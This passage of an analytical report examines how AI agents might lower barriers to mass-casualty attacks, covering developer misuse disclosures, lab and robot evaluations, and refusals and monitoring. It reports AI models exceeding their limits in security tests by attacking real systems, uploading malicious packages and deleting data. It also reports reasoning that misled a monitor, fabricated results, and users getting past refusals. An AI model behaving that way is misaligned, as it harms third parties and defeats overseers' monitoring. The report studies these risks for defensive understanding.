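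The AI misuse that developers have reported follows a similar pattern. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. That November it described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude agents to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in only at a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its output.

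Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check this account. If the account is accurate, by late 2025 agents were doing most of the work in a complex operation, in a field where all the work happens on a computer. The operators used the agents to steal information. States have run such operations with human teams for decades, so the operators could probably have mounted the campaign without agents, but they would have needed more people or more time.

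Nobody can say what share of AI misuse is aimed at money or information and what share at destruction, because developers publish selected cases without a total to compare them with. Bengio and colleagues find that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. In the cases developers have publicised, money, spying and propaganda are far more common aims than killing.

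Cybercrime is weak evidence of how many people want to cause mass death, because stolen passwords and locked files mostly can't kill large numbers of people, and someone who wants mass death has little reason to take up ransomware. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million people had powerful hacking tools for ten years and none of them tried to cause mass death. With zero events in 10 million person-years, the upper bound on the rate of such attempts would be 0.3 per million person-years, tighter than the 0.5 for airline pilots. But that bound would show that destructive intent is rare among capable people only if the tools could have killed large numbers of people.

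The record on drones is less reassuring, because drones can kill. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Violent groups can evidently adopt a cheap weapon quickly when it suits them. The cartels used drones to pursue the money and territory they already wanted. On this evidence, a cheap new capability makes existing kinds of violence more common long before it reveals anyone who wants to kill a whole city.

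### What never reaches the record

Developers can see only what their own users do, and sometimes they miss part of that. On February 10, 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI told a Canadian minister that its automated system had detected her ChatGPT account the year before. Human reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for telling police, and OpenAI banned the account in June 2025. She had a second account, which the company discovered only after police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

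Open-weight models leave even less of a trace, because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer keeps no log. Tech Against Terrorism found that open models without their safety controls complied with almost every terrorism-related request in its tests. The most careful attackers may therefore be the least likely to appear in developers' reports. Juelich's interviews suggest how large the gap between recorded and actual use could be. Most earlier evidence came from what terrorists posted online, and it had given the impression that jihadists used AI mainly for propaganda.

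Refused requests do not reliably show intent, because researchers, novelists, journalists and curious teenagers can set off the same filters as terrorists. Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 prompts based on real terrorist cases to 27 models, and DW reports that 32 per cent produced usable information. Counting the refusals as attempted attacks would attribute well over a thousand attempts to this one group of researchers.

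Even a good filter would mostly catch harmless people. Suppose one in 100,000 of the 700 million weekly users sends a request alarming enough for human review, and seven of those 7,000 people have serious destructive intent. The other 6,993 would never attack anyone. Reporting all 7,000 would swamp the police, but a threshold high enough to avoid that would miss some of the seven. The record also omits people who gave up after a refusal and people who wasted months on a wrong answer.

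## Which technical barriers AI agents would lower

The attackers in the recorded cases mostly asked a chatbot for information and did everything else themselves. An AI agent can do some of that other work, such as running scientific software, writing and testing code, and controlling a machine connected to it. How much this would help depends on what is holding the attacker back. Agents now do much of the computer work of science well, and they are improving quickly but unevenly at physical work. There is hardly any evidence that they make scarce materials easier to get.

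Almost all the evidence on how AI agents would lower technical barriers comes from legitimate science and robotics. Bengio and colleagues explain that studying AI's help with real weapons could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Estimating how an agent would help an attacker therefore means extrapolating from legitimate work.

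### Knowledge and planning

A lack of information rarely stopped the best-resourced groups. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though it had scientists who could read the literature. Lack of information was probably a bigger obstacle for ordinary plotters, since Binder judged that most of them lacked significant chemical or biological skills.

AI models overtook most human specialists on written tests some time ago. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In mid-2026 SecureBio, which evaluates AI models for biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's content filters switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than any human expert on all four knowledge tests. On one test, which covers facts that only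 a handful of specialists in the world know, it scored 68 per cent, about nine points more than OpenAI's previous flagship.

In one of SecureBio's practical tasks, an agent has to rebuild an AI tool for biology by itself from a scientific paper that describes it. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's versions recovered 82 per cent of the original tools' published performance. A person would need to be good at both programming and biology to do the same. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, can work directly in specialist scientific software to inspect data and explore results. The progress extends beyond biology. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

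Agents also make specialised tools easier to use, because a person can ask for a result in plain language and the agent can run the software. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much this helps beginners. They cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards, so difficulty of use may have been the main barrier to untrained people for most of these tools.

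In an OpenAI study of November 2026, GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model without specialised training in protein design, designed small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models supplied the protein sequences and chose which candidates to test. A laboratory tested 322 candidates, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of attachment for all five targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the success rate as 35 designs out of 322, or 10.9 per cent. The specialised model RFdiffusion had a success rate of 19 per cent in its original paper, but the comparison is rough because the two studies were separate.

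To have a 90 per cent chance of at least one working protein, a scientist would have to test about 20 designs at a success rate of 10.9 per cent, or about 11 at 19 per cent. The general-purpose model is therefore less efficient but still useful, and with either model somebody has to make and test the proteins. An unreleased OpenAI model has since scored higher than RFdiffusion on a computer-scored design test, with 43.7 per cent to 27.8, but laboratory experiments have not yet confirmed that result.

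AI companies' assessments of their models have become less reassuring as the models have improved. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI began treating some models as able to "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was Google DeepMind's first model to trigger the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk. Both companies added safeguards because they could not rule out the danger, which is a lower standard than demonstrating it.

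Anthropic still judges that its Mythos models can't replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon, but is less sure than it was. It called that judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and held it "with some uncertainty" for Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed the judgement for Mythos 5.2.

The models still lack judgement. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures" in Mythos 5.2. The model cited literature that had only a shallow connection to the problem, overestimated how new a minor variation was, and was poor at telling which technical details mattered. SecureBio's scientists found GPT-5.6 Sol a real help on difficult tasks, but they still had to contribute their own judgement.

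Experts can supply what the model lacks, which beginners mostly can't do. This may be why Anthropic's strongest warning about Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced attackers.

### Hands-on skill

Money did less to overcome a lack of skill than to overcome other barriers, as the histories of Vector and Aum's biological programme showed. In the Active Site trial, AI models from mid-2025 probably gave beginners only modest help with laboratory work. Those models answered questions, but researchers have since tried letting AI direct a whole series of experiments and control the equipment.

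In December 2025 OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a routine, harmless procedure for copying DNA in bacteria. In each round, the model proposed eight to ten variations, scientists tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that after five rounds, and a separate round on another step, the procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA.

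The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it applies to one particular set-up, and OpenAI does not expect most laboratories to replace the simpler standard method with the new chemistry. The scientists measured each variation only once in the first screen, and many of the best eight did less well when retested. Trained people did all the bench work, so the study tested the model's ideas and did not reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers.

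One result suggests that experience is not always an advantage. The most effective single change involved handling cells in a way that laboratories generally avoid because they consider the cells too fragile. Ouagrham-Gormley treats the habits of experienced workers as knowledge that AI can't get from written sources, but in this case the habit was unnecessary, and the suggestion to drop it came from an AI model.

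The team also built a robot that follows procedures written in plain English, and used it to compare the standard method with an early version of GPT-5's improvements. The improved version was 2.39 times as good as the standard one when people did the work, and 2.13 times as good when the robot did. The robot could therefore identify the better procedure, which is often all that research requires, but with either method it still produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as practised scientists did.

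A laboratory robot makes a narrow range of movements in a space that people have arranged for it, so tests in less orderly surroundings better show how agents cope with the physical world. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs at each task and could keep the notes and code it had written. The firm then tested it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

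In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Models could also solve a chess problem and then make the winning move with a robot hand, but they mostly failed with limp cloth and slippery plates. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

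A success rate of 61 per cent is too low for long jobs. A job of ten steps, each with a 61 per cent chance of success and no second attempts, would succeed 0.7 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent a step, it would succeed 35 per cent of the time, about 50 times as often. Real work usually allows some second attempts, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty. Even so, an agent can look nearly competent at every step and still be useless for the whole job, and a moderate improvement in reliability could change that suddenly.

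In another simulated test, reported in the Chinese news article *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* from 华尔街见闻, four leading language models beat specialised robot-control systems at following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than the best specialised system at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model correctly identified a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Few people would think to write down the knowledge the model was missing, but one sentence supplied it, so some tacit knowledge may be easier to give a machine than Ouagrham-Gormley's history implies.

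Results on real robots are mixed in the same way. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, used GPT-6 Astra to control a two-armed robot. The model succeeded 90 per cent of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software. Each attempt with the model cost about $5. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25 per cent of the time on the easier test. Anthropic likewise found that success depends heavily on how a model is connected to a robot. Models mostly failed when they controlled each joint directly, but they completed real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained by engineers. Setting up that connection still takes a person with some skill.

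### Materials and equipment

A shortage of materials stopped al-Qaeda's nuclear effort and its first attempt at anthrax, but limited chemical work much less. Nuclear material is the clearest case of a barrier that AI agents would not lower, because more knowledge of physics does not change how much fissile material exists or who has it.

Controls are looser in biology and chemistry, but missing supplies still delayed part of GPT-5's harmless experiment. When the model proposed a variation that required something the laboratory didn't have, the scientists postponed it to a later round. This was a minor inconvenience for an established company with ordinary suppliers, but it would be a bigger problem for someone with no laboratory and no good explanation for wanting the item.

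Many controls on materials also depend on who the customer is. A supplier may want a licence or proof that an institution exists, and an agent does not acquire either by becoming more intelligent. Research on whether AI systems could run themselves without human help provides some evidence on identity checks. Bengio and colleagues report that models could not reliably pass the checks needed to rent computing power, though they also reproduce UK AI Security Institute test results in which models did well on some parts of obtaining it. The models in those results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are far behind today's, so the finding may well be out of date for online services. It is probably more relevant to goods that a supplier ships to a physical address, since those checks involve more than a web form.

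Automated laboratories let a person run an experiment without the skill to do it by hand, but somebody still has to buy, stock and repair the machines. The robot in OpenAI's study took two companies to build. A person who used a commercial laboratory would not need to own the equipment, but its operator would have to accept the work.

*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, makes the strongest case that equipment will matter less. It predicts that agents may soon be able to use any physical robot, and any other device with an internet connection, much as they now use software. Its author concedes that agents are slow to respond and may be less reliable than established robot systems, but suspects that both problems are temporary. If that is right, an equipped laboratory will need fewer trained staff, but this will not help someone without such a laboratory to get one.

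No published assessment measures how much agents help people get materials. The low rating for this barrier therefore rests on reasoning about what software can and can't do. That reasoning is very strong for nuclear weapons but weaker for biology, where the necessary materials vary more and some are in common use.

### Delivery

Several groups that had chemical weapons, including the Tamil Tigers and Islamic State, did little damage with them. Reaching the target was the easier part. Mexican cartels adopted drones without any help from AI agents, but a drone that reaches its target must still carry a weapon that can affect many people in weather and surroundings the attackers can't control. A contagious disease is an exception, because the people it infects would spread it.

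There is very little public evidence about AI agents and delivery. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluations usually assess one tool at a time rather than a whole process, that developers withhold some results because they are sensitive, and that chemical risks have had less attention than biological ones. The lack of attention to chemical risks matters here because most of the delivery failures in the historical record involved chemicals.

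Legitimate robotics offers some indirect evidence. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models behaved well when they only read a description of each situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they had to act in them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to bring out failures, so the rate is not a good estimate of how often they would fail in normal use. The results suggest that an agent's performance on written descriptions is a poor guide to how it will behave when it has to perceive its surroundings for itself.

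The models in Artificial Analysis's test had five practice runs, whereas an attack happens once, in an unfamiliar place. But part of delivery is planning, which agents can do well on a computer. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention that Claude has planned a rover's route on Mars. That rover already worked, however, and violent groups have usually lacked a working way to deliver a weapon. Agents have probably done little to make delivery easier so far, but nobody outside governments and a few companies has the data to be confident.

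### Whether the physical barriers will hold

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research on language models and biological design tools. They found that studies of the risk were at an early stage and often speculative, and that the available evidence did not point to an immediate danger from the models of the time. That assessment of the models is now out of date, but the underlying argument for scepticism is still current. Bengio and colleagues restated it in 2026, writing that some experts still see acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures as significant obstacles for novices. OpenAI makes a similar argument about its safeguards for GPT-5.6, saying that severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps" and that blocking any of them can prevent it.

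Sceptics can also point out that people have long been wrong about robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected examples. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in his country to have one by 2020.

The main reply is that agents are improving too quickly for anyone to rely on their current limits. In August 2025 Anthropic asked employees with no robotics expertise to program a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, got stuck trying to connect to it. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did all the tasks the employees had completed, without human help and about 20 times faster than the quickest human team. They add that this is far from solving robotics.

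The wider trend also supports the reply. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) tracks five tests of robot control. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Playground calculates that if the recent pace continues, the best system will be able to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year. Three months of data is a weak basis for a one-year projection, and Playground, whose business is evaluating robot models, also finds that robots are slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. But the jump is large enough that the failures with dishes and laundry may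 not last.

The sceptics are still right about hands-on skill at present, but the reply to them is more convincing about the future. Faster progress in software and robotics does not directly affect the disagreement over materials, because even a robot that could do everything a trained virologist does would still need a laboratory and materials to work with.

Lowering some barriers can raise a group's overall chance of success even if the others remain. The invented group described earlier had a 30 per cent chance at each of four independent steps, and so a 0.8 per cent chance overall. If the steps were knowledge, skill, materials and delivery, and agents raised the group's chance to 90 per cent on knowledge and 50 per cent on skill, its overall chance would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 4 per cent, which is five times as high.

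Now suppose that materials are much harder to get, and the group has only a 1 per cent chance of obtaining them. Its overall chance rises from 0.027 per cent to 0.135 per cent, again a fivefold increase. A strong barrier keeps the danger small, but the danger still grows in proportion as the other barriers weaken. Only a barrier that nobody can pass would prevent this growth, and the need for fissile material comes closest to being one.

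An attack can remain very unlikely even if AI has made it several times likelier, so sceptics who stress the low probability and critics who stress the increase can both be right. In practice, they disagree about how hard it is to obtain the materials for biological weapons and to deliver the weapons, and published studies have hardly measured either difficulty.

### A rating for each barrier

The ratings below are judgements about the leading agents of late 2026, used without their safeguards. "Much" means an agent can now do most of the equivalent legitimate work by itself. "Somewhat" means it can do part of that work or make a person noticeably better at it. "Little" means the barrier is roughly as high as it was before.

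| Barrier | How far agents weaken it | Strength of evidence | What still needs a person or a physical object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific information and computer work | Much | Strong: many tests, by developers and outsiders | Recognising the answers that are wrong |
| Planning and technical judgement | Somewhat | Moderate: expert grading, in small exercises | Deciding which details matter and which ideas are feasible |
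| Hands-on skill | Somewhat, and changing fastest | Moderate for harmless laboratory work, weak for robots outside laboratories | Most bench work, and setting up any robot |
| Biological and chemical materials and equipment | Little | Weak: mostly reasoning, with no direct measurements | The supplies, the laboratory and a supplier willing to sell |
| Nuclear material | Little | Strong, though from history and physics, not tests of AI | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
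| Delivery | Little, except perhaps in planning | Weak: few public studies | A working device, in conditions nobody can fully predict |

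## What changes when agents replace accomplices

Someone who gets past the technical barriers may still need other people. A large plot takes more skills and time than one person has, and every extra member has to accept the aim, stick with it and keep quiet. AI agents could reduce that need even where they add no scientific ability, because they supply labour that nobody has to recruit.

### Why accomplices are hard to find

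Kallenborn and Ackerman think one person would currently find it much harder than a group to threaten humanity's survival. In most cases, every member of such a group would have to want human extinction. People join ordinary terrorist groups because of family ties, a romance or a taste for excitement, but few would accept the end of the world for those reasons. That leaves ideology, and far fewer beliefs could unite a group around extinction than could lead one person to seek it.

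Only three groups in the typology did more than talk, about one every 19 years since 1970. If one person's intent were enough, we would have to count individuals instead of groups. At the rate of American mass shooters, that would be about 100 new people a year worldwide. The real change would be smaller, since many mass shooters probably do not want to kill a whole city.

Recruiting is also dangerous for the plotter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person he approaches has a 1 per cent chance of joining, and that 5 per cent of those who refuse go to the police. The chance that somebody joins before anybody informs is:

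0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = about 17 per cent

If he needs four accomplices, he has to succeed four times, and his chance falls to 0.08 per cent. A cult leader surrounded by believers has much better odds. If one in three of the people he approaches agrees, his chance is 91 per cent for one accomplice and 68 per cent for four. Asahara had thousands of followers before he chose the dozen or so who did Aum Shinrikyo's secret work.

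Older records of biological plots are consistent with this. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998, later extended to the end of 2000) lists 180 confirmed cases that did not involve governments. The number of people involved is known for 65 of them. One person acted alone in 43, two to four people took part in 19, and five or more took part in three. All eight terrorist cases among the 65 involved groups, and most of the people who acted alone were criminals, often with a personal target. Eight cases is a small sample, and the anthrax letters came later, but in this record terrorists seldom tried to use biological weapons alone.

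In the small groups, one member usually had the technical skill and the others directed or supported that person. The skilled member was hard to do without. In the 36 cases where the perpetrators apparently had no scientific or medical training, they obtained a biological agent in only six cases and used one in a single case.

### People who talked

The 1972 RISE plot shows how recruits can end a conspiracy. Its founders, Steven Pera and Allen Schwander, were students in Chicago aged 18 and 19. They first wanted to kill most of humanity and later narrowed the target to the residents of five states around Chicago (Tucker 1999, *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*). Police believed the group had seven or eight members. Two new recruits, apparently alarmed by the founders' intentions, went to the police on January 16. Officers heavily guarded the city's water plants and arrested Pera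 and Schwander two days later.

In Tucker's account, the plot instead collapsed because somebody discovered the bacteria the founders were growing. Both accounts may be partly right, because Carus reports that a hospital where Pera volunteered had already found unauthorised cultures in its laboratory, destroyed them and thrown him out. In either version, other people noticed what the plotters were doing, but they may not have prevented a catastrophe. Police thought the pair were within days of contaminating the water supply, but that is not evidence that the attack would have worked. Carus concludes from his cases that people who wanted mass casualties generally lacked the capability to cause them.

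RISE also wanted members to repopulate the Earth, which no agent could do. The founders therefore promised recruits protection from the disease, and the two informants had already received two of their three injections. Groups that hope to survive the end of the world need followers afterwards, but a person who wants everybody dead needs accomplices only to help with the work, so that need restrains the person only while the work requires them.

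Informants were less useful against closely knit cults. Among the five cases Tucker confirmed in which a group or individual acquired or used biological agents, FBI informants penetrated one group, the anti-government Minnesota Patriots Council. But members of the Oregon commune that contaminated restaurant food informed on it only when the commune fell apart, about a year after the attack. Carus notes that the Japanese authorities learned of Aum's biological attacks only after the cult collapsed and former members confessed. The groups with the strongest hold over their members may therefore be both the most able to recruit for mass killing and the least likely to have members who inform on them.

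Government repression may also discourage people from informing. In *Keep the Informants Talking*, Campbell and Murdie (2023) argue that repression cuts the ties between civilians and the state, so people who know about a plot don't report it. They tested this using data on terrorist organisations and attacks, and concluded that governments may reduce the risk of CBRN terrorism by limiting repression. This fits the finding by Asal and colleagues that groups in certain authoritarian countries were more likely to pursue these weapons. But repression may also make more people want revenge, and it is hard to tell the two effects apart from a statistical link between repression and CBRN terrorism.

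### Work that no longer needs a recruit

According to Kempkey and colleagues, AI appeals to a plotter because it can adapt to problems as they come up while still letting the plotter work alone. Previously, plotters had to choose between a human adviser, who could adapt but might reveal the plot, and a manual, which was safe but couldn't answer questions.

The best evidence that agents can replace a team comes from hacking. Smith (2025) reported on an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that this method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have required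 many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic itself estimated what the attackers could have done without AI, and it chose the cases because they were unusual. Still, the cases are hard to explain if agents only save a team some time.

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, each with its own task, such as writing code, doing research or checking another copy's work. They already had relevant expertise and hardware. They test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours they asked Claude why the test had failed. The agents had taken over work that would once have required trustworthy engineers, but people still had to build and launch the rocket.

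A mass-casualty plot would split in a similar way, with agents doing most of the computer work and people most of the physical work. Even so, replacing part of a team could greatly improve an isolated plotter's chances. The plotter who needed four accomplices had a 17 per cent chance of finding each of them safely. If agents did the work of two, his chance of recruiting everyone he needed would rise from 0.08 to 2.8 per cent, which is 35 times as high. The same help would raise the cult leader's chance from 68 to 83 per cent. The greatest relative benefit therefore goes to plotters whom nobody wants to join, including those whose aims are too extreme or too strange for others to share.

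Someone who needs no accomplices may still have to deal with strangers to get materials. In 2004 a Tennessee man, Demetrius Van Crocker, tried to get nerve agent and explosives for an attack on government facilities, but the person he approached was an undercover FBI agent, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). Twenty years earlier, the owner of a Canadian laboratory-supply firm noticed a suspicious order for dangerous bacteria and called the police. The FBI substituted harmless material and arrested the two men who came to collect it, according to Carus.

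Agents can do some of the paperwork of procurement. Anthropic found that a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had used Claude for work a clerk would otherwise have done, including finding suppliers of goods subject to European export controls. This case adds a little to the evidence about obtaining materials from earlier studies, but it shows only that an agent can help an established buyer with money and customers. The suppliers were still people or companies that could refuse to sell.

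Families and neighbours can inform too. In the Minnesota case, one plotter's wife took a container of poison to the sheriff's office after he threatened her with a shotgun. She would still have been in the house if an agent had replaced his accomplices. But a plot that needs fewer deliveries, meetings and absences gives families and neighbours less to notice.

Among plotters, insiders probably gain the most from an agent. Someone with a job in a suitable laboratory already has equipment, materials and an innocent reason for using them, and may lack only the help of a colleague with a different speciality. Asking a colleague for that help could end the plot, a risk the insider might avoid by asking an agent.

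### Models that refuse and companies that watch

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which in principle protects the public as RISE's reluctant recruits did. But the plotter risks much less when a model refuses. He can ask again or try another company's model, while a person who refuses may go straight to the police. Copies of a model also behave much more alike than human recruits do, so a request that gets past one copy's refusals will probably get past many.

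A plotter can also deceive his helpers, whether they are people or machines. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive science. The Yemeni cell concealed the purpose of its software from Claude, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests.

Refusals can still limit the help people get. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments that would adapt a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that those models had given mostly clerical help. Anthropic does not claim that this researcher, or any other scientist in its biological cases, intended harm.

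In two other biological cases, which involved venoms and toxins, the filters let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential, but this work was research on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The company concluded that filters can't reliably detect a user's intent in such fields, and that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users. Vetting would keep out most people without institutional backing, but an insider would probably pass.

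Monitoring makes up for some of these weaknesses, because a plotter who uses a company's agent gives that company a record of the plot. In one respect this is worse for him than having accomplices, who might be loyal or know only part of the plan. When Anthropic finds serious misuse, it bans the accounts and sometimes shares information with the authorities or other companies.

Monitoring has three limits. Reviewers may see an alarming message without knowing whether it is serious, as OpenAI's did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A ban may not last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to its models, but the operator was back within days. The operator had also arranged for more permissive models to answer requests that Claude refused. Finally, a ban can come too late, as it may have in Yemen, where the cell had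 already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

Open-weight models weaken both refusal and monitoring. People can run versions that no longer refuse, and the developer can't see how they use the model or withdraw it if they misuse it. One China-based actor, who used Claude to build military targeting software, was also running a separate model on an internal network. The protection that leading companies provide depends on how far downloadable models lag behind theirs. When a downloadable model can already do the work, these companies' refusals stop only people who don't know about the alternative or can't set it up.

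Defenders have agents too. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents in which its models had reached the internet, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out, a job no human team could have finished in a reasonable time. Police could use similar tools to sort through tips or seized computers. But in hacking, where both sides already have agents, the attackers have made worrying progress. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it when they did.

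The balance between attackers and defenders in hacking may not carry over to physical attacks. A hacker can try again within minutes, and may face no consequences for a failed attempt, while a person assembling a weapon makes purchases, leaves physical traces and may have only one chance. That should favour the defenders, provided somebody is looking for those signs. There is hardly any public evidence on how much agents help police find violent plots.

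### Whether easier means create new attackers

If some people have never tried to cause mass death because they had nobody to help them, agents might lead them to try. These people would not appear in any database of plots, and nobody knows how many there are. The spread of agent-run hacking is weak evidence about them, since many of the attackers Anthropic caught may have been hackers before they had agents.

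A case from the 1990s suggests that hoaxes can multiply when a frightening weapon suddenly seems within reach. In February 1998 the FBI arrested Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white-supremacist links, for allegedly threatening to release anthrax in Las Vegas. His material turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain. Tucker reports that sensational coverage of the arrest seems to have made anthrax popular with other would-be perpetrators, and a wave of hoaxes followed. FBI investigations involving CBRN materials rose from 74 in 1997 to 181 in 1998, and about 80 per cent of the incidents were hoaxes.

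Publicity about anthrax drew out people who had not acted before, but most of them chose to frighten others with hoaxes, which anyone with an envelope could do. This is some reassurance that a surge of interest in a weapon need not mean a surge of people who want mass death. But a hoax was the only kind of anthrax attack that most of these people could have carried out, and some of them might have done worse with better means.

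Working without a group could also weaken intent. Members of a group encourage one another and make it embarrassing to give up, while a loner with an agent has months to lose interest. On the other hand, he never has to explain his plan to a friend who might talk him out of it. A chatbot that agrees with everything he says could encourage him without raising objections, as one apparently did for the man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle. The effect of replacing people with agents may therefore depend on whether the plotter's friends would have restrained him or urged him on. If he had omnicidal intent, they seem much more likely to have restrained him.

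### Harm that nobody intended

An accomplice who misunderstands the plan can do damage that the leader never wanted, and an AI agent can do damage even when the person it works for doesn't want to hurt anyone. In 2026 Anthropic discovered four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did, because an outside company had set up the tests incorrectly.

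In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it worked out that they were real. When Anthropic reran that episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack. The fourth case, which Anthropic has studied less, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

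Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three of these cases. The company at first regarded them as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. In September it judged the models more harshly, finding that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

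Anthropic found no sign that the models had concealed their actions, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and extra safeguards are running. The September findings are a developer's account of its own products, so independent scrutiny is important, and Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate. Correct network settings would have prevented these four incidents, but not every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

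When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they may do so less often on real systems.

These findings also matter for deliberate attacks. RISE's recruits went to the police once they understood what the founders meant to do. A model that explains away signs of real harm provides much less of this protection, even if it has been trained to refuse openly murderous requests. The same habit can mislead monitoring systems. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged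 about half.

The four incidents involved seven runs out of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, or about one in 69 million. Most of the other runs probably had no access to real systems and no instruction to attack anything, so the rate among runs that had both must be far higher. Nobody died, and the damage consisted of stolen data, deleted records and compromised computers. An agent that controlled laboratory equipment or weapons could do more harm by making the same kind of mistake. This danger grows with the number of agents at work and with what their owners allow them to control, so the number of people with serious destructive intent does not put an upper limit on it.

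## Forecasts and risk models that combine intent and capability
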